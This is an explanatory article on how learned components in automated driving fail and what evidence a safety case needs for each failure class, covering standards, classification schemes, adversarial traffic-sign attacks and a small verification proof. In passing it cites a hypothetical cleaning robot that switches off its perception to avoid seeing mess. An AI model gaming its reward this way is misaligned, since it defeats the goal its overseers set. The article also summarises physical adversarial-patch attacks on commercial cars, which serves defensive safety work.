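# Types of AI failure in highly automated driving and the evidence each needs in a safety case

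## Learned driving components and the safety case

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions, with no driver supervising. Robotaxis in several American cities run on such systems, and developers are building them for long-haul trucks. Much of the software consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from programmed rules. Before a developer puts such a vehicle on public roads, it needs good reasons to think that these components will not hurt people. It sets out those reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. The evidence needed depends on how the components can fail.

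The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its standard J3016, which supplies the industry's vocabulary. At level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver watches the road throughout and remains responsible. At level 3 the human may look away but has to take over when the system requests it. At level 4 nobody has to take over, because the system brings the vehicle to a safe stop if something fails or conditions turn bad. Waymo's robotaxis are level 4. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Tesla's FSD (Supervised) as able to carry out an entire trip to a chosen destination. However well it drives, the driver must monitor it all the way, so it is a level 2 product and not an automated driving system (ADS).

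Level 3 and 4 systems are designed to drive only within their operational design domain (ODD), a set of conditions specified by the developer. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) adopt the J3016 definition of the ODD in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. It covers weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. For example, an ODD might be the surface streets of a single city, day and night, without snow. A human driver who meets a snowstorm can judge whether to go on. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that without a driver, the system has to enforce its own limits. It must refuse a trip that starts outside the ODD, and it needs an acceptably safe response if an unforeseen condition takes it outside the ODD during a trip.

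### Where learning sits in the driving task

Engineers have traditionally divided automated driving into four steps. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, lanes and signs. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Any of these steps may contain a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. For perception, these are typically images in which people have labelled pedestrians and signs.

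An end-to-end network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration commands without boundaries between the steps, and training adjusts the whole network together. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. The network first learns to imitate recorded human driving, then trains further on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, with a numerical reward for safe and smooth behaviour. Tesla moved to a single network with version 12 of FSD in 2024 and dropped thousands of lines of hand-written code. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, said that the training corrections run from the controls all the way back to the sensor inputs.

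The contrast between modules and one network is less sharp than the companies' marketing suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large learned parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's trajectory. Waymo trains the parts jointly, so in that respect its system is end-to-end too. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which can also be used for a network with separate modules.

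Other developers fall in between. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, lists localization, perception, prediction, planning and control as separate functions in its Safety Case Framework (2026). Torc, which is developing driverless trucks, trains perception, prediction and planning modules end to end and surrounds them with fixed rules. Aurora, another trucking company, has one part of its planner propose many possible behaviours and another rank them, according to its *AI Alignment*. It treats the clear rules of the traffic code as invariants that the vehicle must always obey.

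The choice between a modular and an end-to-end system matters to a safety case mainly because it affects what testers can inspect. If a perception module outputs a list of objects, testers can compare the list with what was actually in the scene and count the misses. With a network that outputs only steering and acceleration, they cannot make this comparison and have to judge the driving as a whole. Waymo goes further in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), warning that pure end-to-end systems risk failures whose cause nobody can trace. One of its vice-presidents added, in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that such systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo's post gives no comparative figures that would let an outsider check these stronger claims, though the argument about inspection does not depend on them. Axios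 also noted that the standards Waymo wants would favour the company with the longest testing record.

### Hazard and risk

In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, harm means injury to people and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Abrecht and colleagues give the usual shorthand, exposure times severity. Added up over every kind of harmful event *i*, that gives

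R = Σ eᵢ × sᵢ

where eᵢ is how often the event happens per mile and sᵢ how bad it is. Suppose a vehicle scrapes a kerb once in 10,000 miles, with severity 1, and strikes a pedestrian once in 10 million miles, with severity 1,000. Both events then contribute the same amount to R, although the kerb turns up a thousand times as often in the driving logs.

Ordinary training minimises the average error over the examples, counting each one equally. How often a situation occurs in the data therefore affects training, but its severity does not unless the developer gives some errors more weight or shows the network more of the dangerous cases. A perception network can have excellent average accuracy even if most of its risk is concentrated in a handful of images.

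ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable when it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. That definition includes no numerical threshold, so Zoox sets its own. It estimates the miles per collision, per injury and per fatality for the whole system, and compares them with published data on human drivers, adjusted for the mix of road speeds in its ODD. The estimate has to meet a target that Zoox describes as "significantly safer" than the human benchmark. Adding up risk in this way goes further than common automotive practice. Koopman and Widen describe that practice as reducing the risk of each hazard separately, and ISO 26262 does not require engineers to total the risk that remains.

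### When nothing broke

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a camera losing power, a memory cell flipping, or a software defect making the brake controller behave in a way its designers did not intend. The engineer identifies the hazards that such faults could cause and rates each one by severity, exposure and controllability (the chance that someone can still avert the harm). The rating determines how strict the countermeasures have to be. Koopman and Widen observe that controllability is an awkward criterion for a car with nobody at the wheel. Zoox applies this process to the sensors, computers, actuators and firmware of its vehicle platform, and injects faults to see whether the backup systems respond.

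A system that perfectly carries out its design can still be unsafe in traffic, although the method assumes otherwise. For example, a perception network can run exactly as designed, on healthy hardware, and miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but is not good enough. The specification may omit a situation that matters, or the technical performance may be inadequate because sensors have limited range and models make errors.

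A 2026 recall fits the SOTIF pattern. In July, Zoox filed a safety recall report covering up to 105 robotaxis with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. The defect was a limit on what the software could do, so a test for failed parts would have been the wrong way to look for it.

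ISO 21448 describes such events as a causal chain, which Abrecht and colleagues illustrate with a stop sign. The *triggering condition* is an adversarial patch placed in the scene, a printed pattern that misleads neural networks. The patch activates a *functional insufficiency*, the network's susceptibility to such patterns, which Abrecht and colleagues attribute to the general brittleness of deep networks. The result is an *output insufficiency*, in which the network misses the sign. If nothing else intervenes, the vehicle exhibits *hazardous behaviour* by driving into the intersection without stopping.

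The chain can stop at any link. In a variant of the example, the vehicle meets a type of stop sign that was absent from the training data, and the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires a stop, so the car still stops. A second sensor, a separate check on the planned trajectory, or a map that already contains the stop sign could also keep an error from causing harm. The error rate of a network considered in isolation is therefore a poor measure of danger, because many errors are harmless and the few that matter may hardly affect the total.

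How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails independently of the first. In a hypothetical case, if the network misses one sign in 1,000 and the check fails to catch one in 100 of those misses, the vehicle runs one sign in 100,000. But if the condition that misleads the network also misleads the check, the rate can rise towards one in 1,000. Zoox states that its collision check uses its own perception and algorithms. Waymo calls its validation layer independent. That layer tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, but it is itself AI-based, and the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. Either arrangement may be acceptable, but the developer has to demonstrate independence, ideally by testing under the conditions that cause the main system to fail.

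The chain also shows why a developer cannot fix missed stop signs just by collecting examples and training on them. Abrecht and colleagues stress that very different triggers can lead to the same wrong output and call for different remedies. A patch, a new sign design or a branch across the sign may each cause the system to miss a stop sign, but training on more photographs of ordinary stop signs would do little about the patch. Researchers therefore classify failures by their source as well as by the resulting error.

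### Verification, validation and the trained network

Engineers gather evidence through verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it is safe in its intended use. Suppose the specification requires the perception module to detect an unobstructed stop sign from 60 metres in daylight. A test on such signs can verify that. But if half the stop signs in the ODD stand behind trees, the module may pass the test and the vehicle may still be unsafe. Only validation under real conditions of use would reveal this.

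Trained networks make verification harder. According to *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, Salay and colleagues concluded in 2017 that machine learning could satisfy a large part of ISO 26262 but not all of it. One obstacle is the specification. An engineer can list the requirements for a hand-written braking routine and check the code against them, but nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and light. The training data has to replace that specification, and it is inherently incomplete. Abrecht and colleagues make the same point about the ODD, which people can describe in terms of weather and road types, but which has practically infinite combinations at the pixel level.

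Neural networks are also hard to review because their driving behavior is not written as code that an engineer can read. ISO 26262 calls for software that engineers can break into smaller parts and check separately, and some of its prescribed techniques make sense only for conventional programming languages. Reviewers can inspect all of a network's parameters, but they cannot predict by reading them what the network will do in a given traffic situation.

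Developers are left with measuring the network's performance on samples. If it detects the sign in 3,000 test approaches without a miss, they can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about one in 1,000, provided the approaches are independent and resemble those the vehicle will meet. They may not resemble them, because the sample may be skewed and the world changes after developers collect it. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which many detection datasets lack and which a network would generally classify as pedestrians. Scooter riders travel faster than pedestrians, so a planner that relies on the label may predict the wrong movement.

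### A safety case for one stop sign

A safety case consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, a safety case applies to a given use in a given environment, so a case for Phoenix does not automatically apply to Boston. One such claim might be that, within its operational design domain (ODD), a vehicle stops at stop signs reliably enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. A developer might divide this claim as follows.

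| Part of the claim | Evidence | What the argument must establish |
|---|---|---|
| The perception network detects the sign in time | Results on recorded approaches kept out of training | That these approaches resemble those in the ODD |
| The planner stops the vehicle once it has the sign | Simulation and closed-course runs | That simulated traffic and braking match the road |
| The vehicle can still brake after a component fails | Fault-injection tests | That the injected faults include the ones that matter |
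| The developer ran the tests as planned | Internal audit reports | That the auditors would have found a lapse |

The last row matters because a detection rate means little if engineers removed the difficult images from the test without saying so. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* accordingly counts audit reports on the company's own processes among the kinds of evidence a safety case needs.

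Most safety cases are vulnerable in the right-hand column. A developer can run any number of simulations, but they support the claim about the planner only as far as the simulator is realistic. Zoox updates its case before every safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, and clears the change only if the estimated total risk still meets its targets. That is a demanding test, but Zoox chose the targets and methods itself. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) makes the fair point that publishing the framework gives outsiders something concrete to examine but is not an independent certification.

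UL 4600 also leaves much to the developer. Koopman and Widen point out that whoever writes the safety case also decides what counts as acceptably safe. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, some by stopping in the way. If a developer counts only crashes, a vehicle that stops because it cannot handle a situation would count as a success, even if it blocks a fire engine.

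## What a problem class is, and the classifications proposed

No developer can gather separate evidence against every failure a vehicle might have, so developers have to group the failures. In 2022 Moritz Wäschle and colleagues searched the research literature for suitable groups. Two of the four research questions in their paper, *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, are which problem classes exist for AI safety in highly automated driving and whether suitable validation approaches exist for each. They found more than 55 relevant publications in a pool of 14,996, and another 80 through reference lists.

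The review describes two classes. In *non-linear behaviour*, engineers know the system and its surroundings well, but the output is not proportional to the input. The example is a friction clutch, which has a fixed purpose and context and a design that engineers have refined for years. In an *unknown environment*, the purpose is just as clear, but the surroundings may change. A lane-keeping assistant must work in weather and with road markings that its developers can only partly test, so they will miss some failures.

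Wäschle and colleagues present both classes as tasks that AI might do better than conventional control. Reading them as types of AI failure goes further, and it changes "non-linear" from a property of the controlled system, such as the physics of a clutch, to a property of the neural network itself. The review describes the consequence in a later passage on adversarial robustness, where changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. A safety case has to address the network's non-linearity regardless of the physics of the system it controls.

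The review draws on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for the causes of accidents. Amodei and colleagues define accidents there as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems, and they name three origins. First, the objective function, the quantity that training tries to maximise or minimise, may be wrong. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its perception. Second, the objective may require too many resources to evaluate often, so the system gets only occasional feedback. Third, the system may behave badly because of how it learns, which includes dangerous experiments during training and distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it meets in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes the principle behind the list, which is to sort problems by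 where in the design process things went wrong.

Wäschle and colleagues illustrate the learning problems with a vehicle whose surroundings change as new devices and infrastructure appear, and they count this as a case of insufficient training data. The example fits awkwardly, because a network can learn everything in its data correctly and then encounter a junction that the city rebuilt a month after training. More careful training would not help in that case, where somebody has to find out that the junction has changed.

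In the review, Wäschle and colleagues answer their question about validation by sorting the methods by age rather than by problem class. The classical approaches are published standards and concepts more than ten years old, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The new ones are tailored to machine learning, such as training and checking a network against adversarial inputs. Wäschle and colleagues come closest to matching methods with classes when they remark that classical approaches concentrate on SAE levels 1 to 3 and on known environments, so higher levels need new ones. They concede that other subdivisions might be helpful.

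### Situations, causes and states of knowledge

Other researchers and standards bodies have proposed classifications, but these are hard to compare because they group different things. Some group situations on the road, others causes inside the system or its development, and others what the developers know.

The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. Developers work to shrink the two hazardous areas. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes the clauses that govern this work. Clause 10 covers verification and validation in the known hazardous scenarios, clause 11 covers exploration to uncover unknown ones, and clause 13 covers the search for further problems once the vehicles are in operation.

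A scenario moves from one area to another when somebody discovers it, and moves again when the developers fix the problem. The areas therefore record a state of knowledge, and the same event can be known to one company and unknown to its competitor. As Burton and McDermid (2023) point out in *Closing the gaps*, the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for when few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. They expect that some will always remain in systems this complex.

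Burton and McDermid themselves sort by type of uncertainty. *Specification uncertainty* concerns what safe behaviour is and whether the description of the operational design domain is complete. *Technical uncertainty* concerns how the components will perform, for example when a network reacts differently to two similar inputs. *Assurance uncertainty* concerns the safety argument, whose evidence may be too thin or out of date. They also distinguish uncertainties by how well anyone can express them:

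- Statistical uncertainty has numbers attached, such as the share of signs a camera misses in rain.
- Scenario uncertainty allows a description without a probability. An engineer can picture a burst water main flooding a junction but may have no idea how often to expect one.
- Ontological uncertainty is ignorance of something relevant without any awareness of the gap, so neither the system nor the people assuring it can allow for it. Reducing it takes measures from outside the system.

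Their analysis assumes machine learning for specific tasks and leaves out end-to-end driving, which they regarded as raising too many open questions.

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch classify failures by cause, listing 14 *safety concerns*, or sources of weakness in a perception network, in four groups. The open-world group covers an ODD that nobody can specify fully, data that cover only part of it, and a world that keeps changing. The data group includes poor labels, biases and *domain mismatch*, which arises when the training data come from a different camera, region or simulator. The third group covers characteristics of the network itself, including brittleness, unreliable estimates of its own uncertainty, and the difficulty of understanding how it produces its outputs. The fourth group covers problems with analysis and evaluation, such as metrics that give distant and near objects equal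 weight.

The grouping helps a company decide which team should handle which concern. It is less useful for sorting failures, because some concerns, such as leakage between datasets, do not produce a failure of their own. If nearly identical frames from one drive are in both the training and the test data, the test will overstate the network's performance. That undermines the evidence against every kind of failure the test was meant to find. The list is also limited to perception networks trained largely on labelled data, so it is of little use for a planner that has learned the wrong priorities.

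Perception researchers have also sorted situations, usually under the name *corner cases*. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, arrange them in five levels, roughly from the easiest to the hardest to detect:

- Pixel level: part or all of the image is spoiled, as when the sun at the end of a tunnel overexposes the camera or a leaf lands on the windscreen.
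- Domain level: the general surroundings differ, as after heavy snow or on leaving the Channel Tunnel for a country that drives on the left.
- Object level: something unfamiliar appears, such as a bear in a residential street.
- Scene level: familiar things turn up in unusual places or numbers, such as a tree that a storm has blown onto the road, or a demonstration.
- Scenario level: the difficulty shows only over a sequence of images, as when a person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer.

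A corner case in this sense need not be rare or new, because the scenario level includes risky situations that the system has met before, such as overtaking a cyclist. Heidecker and colleagues, in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021), complained that the field lacked consistent definitions. They extended the scheme to radar and lidar and reduced it to a sensor layer, a content layer for single frames and a temporal layer. According to Breitenstein's *What Does Really Count* (2023), Heidecker and colleagues also added a layer for errors that arise inside the software, such as a missed detection. The scheme therefore includes causes as well as situations.

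*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that corner cases based on scenarios are less applicable to learned perception. A network depends on how well its training data represent a situation, and a scene that looks odd to a person may be well represented. The paper therefore defines corner cases as thinly populated regions of the training data and divides them into semantic and covariate ones. In the usual machine learning sense, semantic differences are in what an image shows, and covariate differences are in how it looks.

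Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, in *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, come closest to pairing classes with evidence. They assess methods for producing or maintaining safety evidence against eight challenges, ranging from uncertainty about the environment to frequent software releases. For example, they judge that out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether an input resembles the training data, can partly reduce uncertainty about the environment but not uncertainty about how other road users will interact with the vehicle. However, they treat the validation of learned components as a single challenge, which is too coarse to distinguish a network that a shadow can mislead from one whose training data are out of date.

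One hypothetical failure shows how far the schemes diverge. A city introduces a new design of stop sign, and the perception network misses it.

| Classification | What it sorts | Where the missed sign would fall |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Causes, by stage of design | Learning problems, as distribution shift |
| ISO 21448 | States of knowledge | Unknown and hazardous, until someone discovers it |
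| Abrecht and colleagues | Causes | Open-world context, as a shift over time |
| Burton and McDermid | States of knowledge | Technical uncertainty, and ontological too if nobody expected new signs |
| Breitenstein and colleagues | Situations | Object level |
| Gyllenhammar and colleagues | Challenges for assurance | Uncertainty about the environment, and learned components |

These classifications are all valid, but they serve different purposes. The corner-case levels are more useful to a team designing a detector for strange objects, while the ISO areas are more useful to a manager deciding how long to keep exploring. Most of the schemes were not designed for working out what evidence to collect for a safety case.

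### A test for a useful class

For a safety case, two failures belong in the same class if the same kind of evidence would have revealed both, regardless of how they looked on the road.

Suppose one vehicle runs a stop sign because a shadow across the sign makes the network give the wrong output, and another runs the newly designed stop sign from the table. The output is wrong in the same way in both cases. Testers could have found the first failure by slightly altering thousands of images of familiar signs and looking for sudden changes in the output. That test would have missed the second failure because none of the images contained the new design. To find it, testers would have had to compare the signs on the city's streets with those in the data.

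A vehicle might brake hard on an empty road because a reflection makes the network report a pedestrian. This is the opposite of running a stop sign, but testing with slightly altered images of familiar road scenes could have exposed the failure, so it belongs in the same class as the shadow example.

ISO 21448 passes this test when it separates known scenarios, which call for direct tests, from unknown ones, which call for exploration. But a developer's known scenarios may include both a shadow on a stop sign and a driver coming the wrong way down a motorway, and the work needed to gather evidence on them has little in common. The safety concerns, by contrast, are divided too finely. Abrecht and colleagues separate a shift over time from a mismatch between regions, which is reasonable because different teams have to fix them. However, comparing the data with the streets where the vehicle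 will drive could reveal either problem.

### Five working classes

Four questions about a failure lead to classes that mostly pass the test. They are easiest to use in order.

1. **Was the situation anticipated?** If the vehicle meets an object or condition that its developers had not thought of, the failure belongs to the class *unknown environment*. Tests drawn from the developers' own list of scenarios cannot reveal it.
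2. **Did it exist when the data were collected?** Developers know that cities close roads and move signals, but they do not know which ones will be next. If roads, signs, signals or closures differ from those in the training data or the map, the class is *changed infrastructure*.
3. **How often does it occur?** A situation can be on the developers' list and still occur too seldom for the system to learn it, or for anyone to test it, from ordinary driving. That is a *rare event*.
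4. **Was the right behaviour specified?** If the system does what it was trained or told to do, and that is not what was wanted, it has a *wrong objective*. More examples of the same training signal would only make it better at the wrong thing.

The remaining class, *non-linear behaviour*, covers failures in situations that were anticipated, present in the data, common and correctly specified. In these failures, a small change in input causes a large and wrong change in output in a situation that the system otherwise handles.

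No standard sets this list. Two of the names come from Wäschle and colleagues, though they meant something else by their non-linear class. The changed infrastructure class develops an example they gave of insufficient training data, and the wrong objectives class goes back to Amodei and colleagues. Corner-case research has long studied rare events but tends to group them with new ones. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason to separate the two. Electric scooters were new when they appeared, but they soon became common. A developer could collect plenty of recordings of them within weeks of noticing them, but could not do the same for aircraft landing on a motorway, however long they waited.

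Rahmani and colleagues also explain why there is no agreed threshold for "rare". It depends on the system, its ODD and the safety target, and the definition they adopt ties it to fleet size. An event that happens once in 10 million miles will probably not occur in a test programme of 1 million miles, but a fleet that drives 10 million miles a week will meet it about once a week. Fleet growth alone can therefore force developers to deal with an event they might have ignored.

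The five classes don't cover every failure. They leave out a network that regularly misses ordinary stop signs in normal daylight, but a class for this is hardly necessary because a test on recordings kept out of training would expose the failure. A new type of delivery robot that the developers expected but had no recordings of is harder to classify, because it is neither unanticipated nor infrastructure. The evidence required is most similar to that for changed infrastructure, since the remedy is to notice what has appeared on the streets since the data were collected.

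Hindsight is a bigger problem than the gaps. After an accident, almost any situation looks as if somebody should have anticipated it, and a company may prefer to call it unforeseeable. The fairest check is the list of hazards and scenarios the developer had written down when it released the software. Outsiders can rarely see that list, so their classification of a real incident will often be provisional.

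### A fallen traffic light

The classes can overlap. For example, a storm could knock down a traffic light and leave it lying across one lane of a junction with its green lamp still lit.

If the developers never considered that a traffic light might lie on the road, the vehicle has met an unknown object. The junction has also changed, because the pole has fallen. The map still shows a working light there, but the vehicle has to treat the junction as one without lights. Developers who had considered the event would call it rare, since even a large fleet will record few examples. The network may also show non-linear behaviour as the vehicle approaches, reporting a traffic light in one frame and nothing in the next although the image has barely changed. If the planner has learned to go on green regardless of where the light is, it may drive towards the wreckage exactly as trained, which points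 to a wrong objective.

Breitenstein and colleagues would probably avoid this difficulty, because they put a fallen tree at the scene level, as a familiar object in an unusual place, and a fallen traffic light fits the same description. The single label is tidier, but it obscures at least two separate dangers. The first is an obstacle in the lane, which testers can study by placing various objects on a closed course. The second is a junction without its signal, and those tests would not show how the vehicle deals with cross traffic there.

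The event can therefore belong to more than one class. If a vehicle hit the fallen light, investigators could ask which tests would have caught the error that led to the collision, and those tests might well fall under two or three classes. Before deployment, a developer who has thought of the event should look for evidence under every class it belongs to.

### Starting from the vehicle's behaviour

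Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and MAN, argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that researchers and standards separate AI problems too strictly from other ones. Much of the difficulty, they say, comes from driving in an open world and would also affect hand-written software. They therefore think engineers should start by describing the vehicle's dangerous behaviour, not with AI-specific causes, and only then analyse whether a broken part, a poor sensor, a learned component or a gap in the specification is to blame.

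Their example is a vehicle driving past a row of parked cars while a pedestrian, hidden between two of them, is about to step out. The hazardous behaviour is to keep following the lane at a speed that leaves too little time to brake. They trace this to the fact that nobody specified hidden areas that might contain pedestrians, so the system cannot predict that someone will emerge from one. This explanation applies to any kind of software. An AI-specific requirement follows only when they assume that perception and decision-making are learned. The training data must then contain labelled hidden areas.

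The objection also applies to the five classes. An unknown object, a moved signal, a rare event or a badly chosen objective could also make a vehicle with no learned components fail. Non-linear behaviour is the class most nearly specific to learned components, but forms of it occur in conventional control too. Nolte and colleagues accept that some problems are specific to AI, including large changes in output after slight changes in input, the opacity of the models, and the need to show that a dataset covers the situations in which the system will operate.

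But testers cannot tell from a list of dangerous behaviours where to look for them. The vehicle in the example might hit the pedestrian because nobody specified hidden areas, or because the network briefly fails to detect her when a van's shadow falls across her coat. Labelling hidden areas in the training data would address only the first cause. Abrecht and colleagues described the same difficulty with missed stop signs.

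ISO 21448 includes both kinds of analysis. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe clause 6 as studying hazardous behaviour and its effects without regard to causes, and clause 7 as searching for the causes. They also show how the two clauses connect. A single missed detection is usually harmless because the vehicle can brake harder a moment later, but a persistent one may lead to a collision. An analysis of the vehicle's behaviour can therefore set a limit on how long the network may miss an obstacle.

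Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and should detect it from 60 metres away. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 13.9² / (2 × 5), or about 19 metres, to stop, so it can travel the other 41 metres before detecting the vehicle. The network can therefore miss the vehicle for just under three seconds, ignoring any delay in the software and brakes. This limit is the same whatever causes the miss. Testers can alter images of ordinary parked cars to find out whether a shadow could make the network miss one for that long, but they cannot use those images to find out how the network responds to a kind of vehicle that nobody had thought to include.

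## Non-linear behaviour in a known environment

In the friction clutch example, the purpose and context are fixed, but the function the controller has to compute is difficult because a little more pressure may do almost nothing at one point in the clutch's travel and make the car lurch at another. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* suggests using a conventional algorithm to determine how much pressure is permissible and whether the clutch may close at all, and an AI controller to find how to close it with the most comfort and least wear. If the AI controller chooses badly, the passengers feel a jolt, but the pressure stays within its limit.

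Suppose a woman is standing at a kerb in daylight. A pedestrian detector reports her in one video frame, misses her in the next and reports her again in the third, although the three images are nearly identical. The detector's purpose and surroundings are as familiar as the clutch's, and its training data contained thousands of people like her. But engineers cannot put a conventional limit on this network, because nobody has a formula for determining from the pixels whether a pedestrian is present.

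### Small changes with large effects

Abrecht and colleagues call this weakness brittleness. A network is brittle if changing the input without altering its meaning can greatly change the prediction. In one example they cite, researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey, and the network then detected a person. Changes in light, weather or sensor noise can have a similar effect.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this behaviour. A network might add up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If every pixel changes by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1, which may be enough to change the answer. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by only about 0.01. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a network can be steady under ordinary noise and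 still change its answer when many tiny changes shift the total in the same direction.

An *adversarial example*, such as the stop sign with the printed patch, is an input that somebody has altered to exploit this behaviour. To make a model more robust, developers can add such examples to the training data or change the quantity that training minimises. Wäschle and colleagues cite some studies in which the added robustness reduced accuracy, and others that achieved both robustness and accuracy.

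Brittleness can also appear over time without any attacker. Abrecht and colleagues describe objects that a network detects only sporadically over a short video, or with widely varying confidence. This makes it harder for the tracker to link detections from frame to frame and for the fusion software to combine data from the sensors. An average miss rate does not show this problem. Over ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second, one detector might miss a pedestrian in every tenth frame, while another might miss the pedestrian in 30 consecutive frames. Both miss 10% of the frames, but the second detector loses the pedestrian for a full second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres.

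### Altered signs and commercial cars

Researchers have attacked traffic-sign recognition with printed patterns since at least 2017, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Most of this work used research models, so it was unclear how far the results applied to cars that people can buy.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four vehicle models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars, using patterns developed on public research models because they had no access to the cars' software. The patterns failed in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, research model and vehicle. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average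 of 51.6% in the papers that had introduced the attacks. But some attacks worked every time against a particular function, including one attack whose original paper had reported a success rate below 20%.

Wang and colleagues think memory explains much of the difference. Once these cars detect a sign, they store its type and position until they pass it, however long that takes. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign only has to succeed once.

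If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, then

P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over an approach with 20 moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall in only about 12% of approaches. An attack that produces a false sign 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in about 88%. Consecutive frames are not really independent, so these figures exaggerate the contrast, but the direction is right. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% or so to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network completely.

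The same reasoning applies to natural flicker in the network's detections. Remembering detected signs helps the car tolerate frames in which the network misses a stop sign, but it can also make a single false detection persist until the car has driven past the supposed sign. Testing the network alone would therefore overstate the danger of missed signs and understate the danger of false detections.

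The study is better evidence about driver-assistance products than about driverless vehicles. Wang and colleagues estimate that their sample represents at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they do not name the four models. Their tests used deliberate attacks, so a car that passed these tests could still misread a sign in low sun.

### A proof for a very small network

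Tests can only sample the possible changes to an input. Formal verification tries to prove a claim for all of them, and a network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose x can lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, and the safety requirement is that the output stays below 0.15.

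The method that needs the least computation is to work out the range of each unit separately. Since x − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the first unit outputs between 0 and 0.1, and so does the second. This gives an upper bound of 0.2 on their sum, which is too high to prove the requirement. The bound is loose because it adds the two maximums, although one unit reaches its maximum only at x = 1.1 and the other only at x = 0.9.

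Splitting the range at x = 1 removes the impossible combination:

| Range of x | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(1 − x) | Bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1, without a split | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Below 1 | 0 | at most 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 and above | at most 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The output is at most 0.1 in both halves, so the requirement holds for every x in the range, including values that nobody tested. If the requirement had been "below 0.05", the verifier could have disproved it with a counterexample such as x = 1.1, where the output is 0.1.

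Interval bounds need the split, but the verifier can avoid it here by bounding each unit with a straight line. Over this range, ReLU(x − 1) is at most 0.5(x − 1) + 0.05, and ReLU(1 − x) is at most 0.5(1 − x) + 0.05. When the verifier adds the two bounds, the terms with x cancel and leave exactly 0.1. This works because the straight lines show how each unit depends on the input, which separate ranges do not. In deeper networks the small errors of such lines accumulate from layer to layer, and the verifier usually still has to split.

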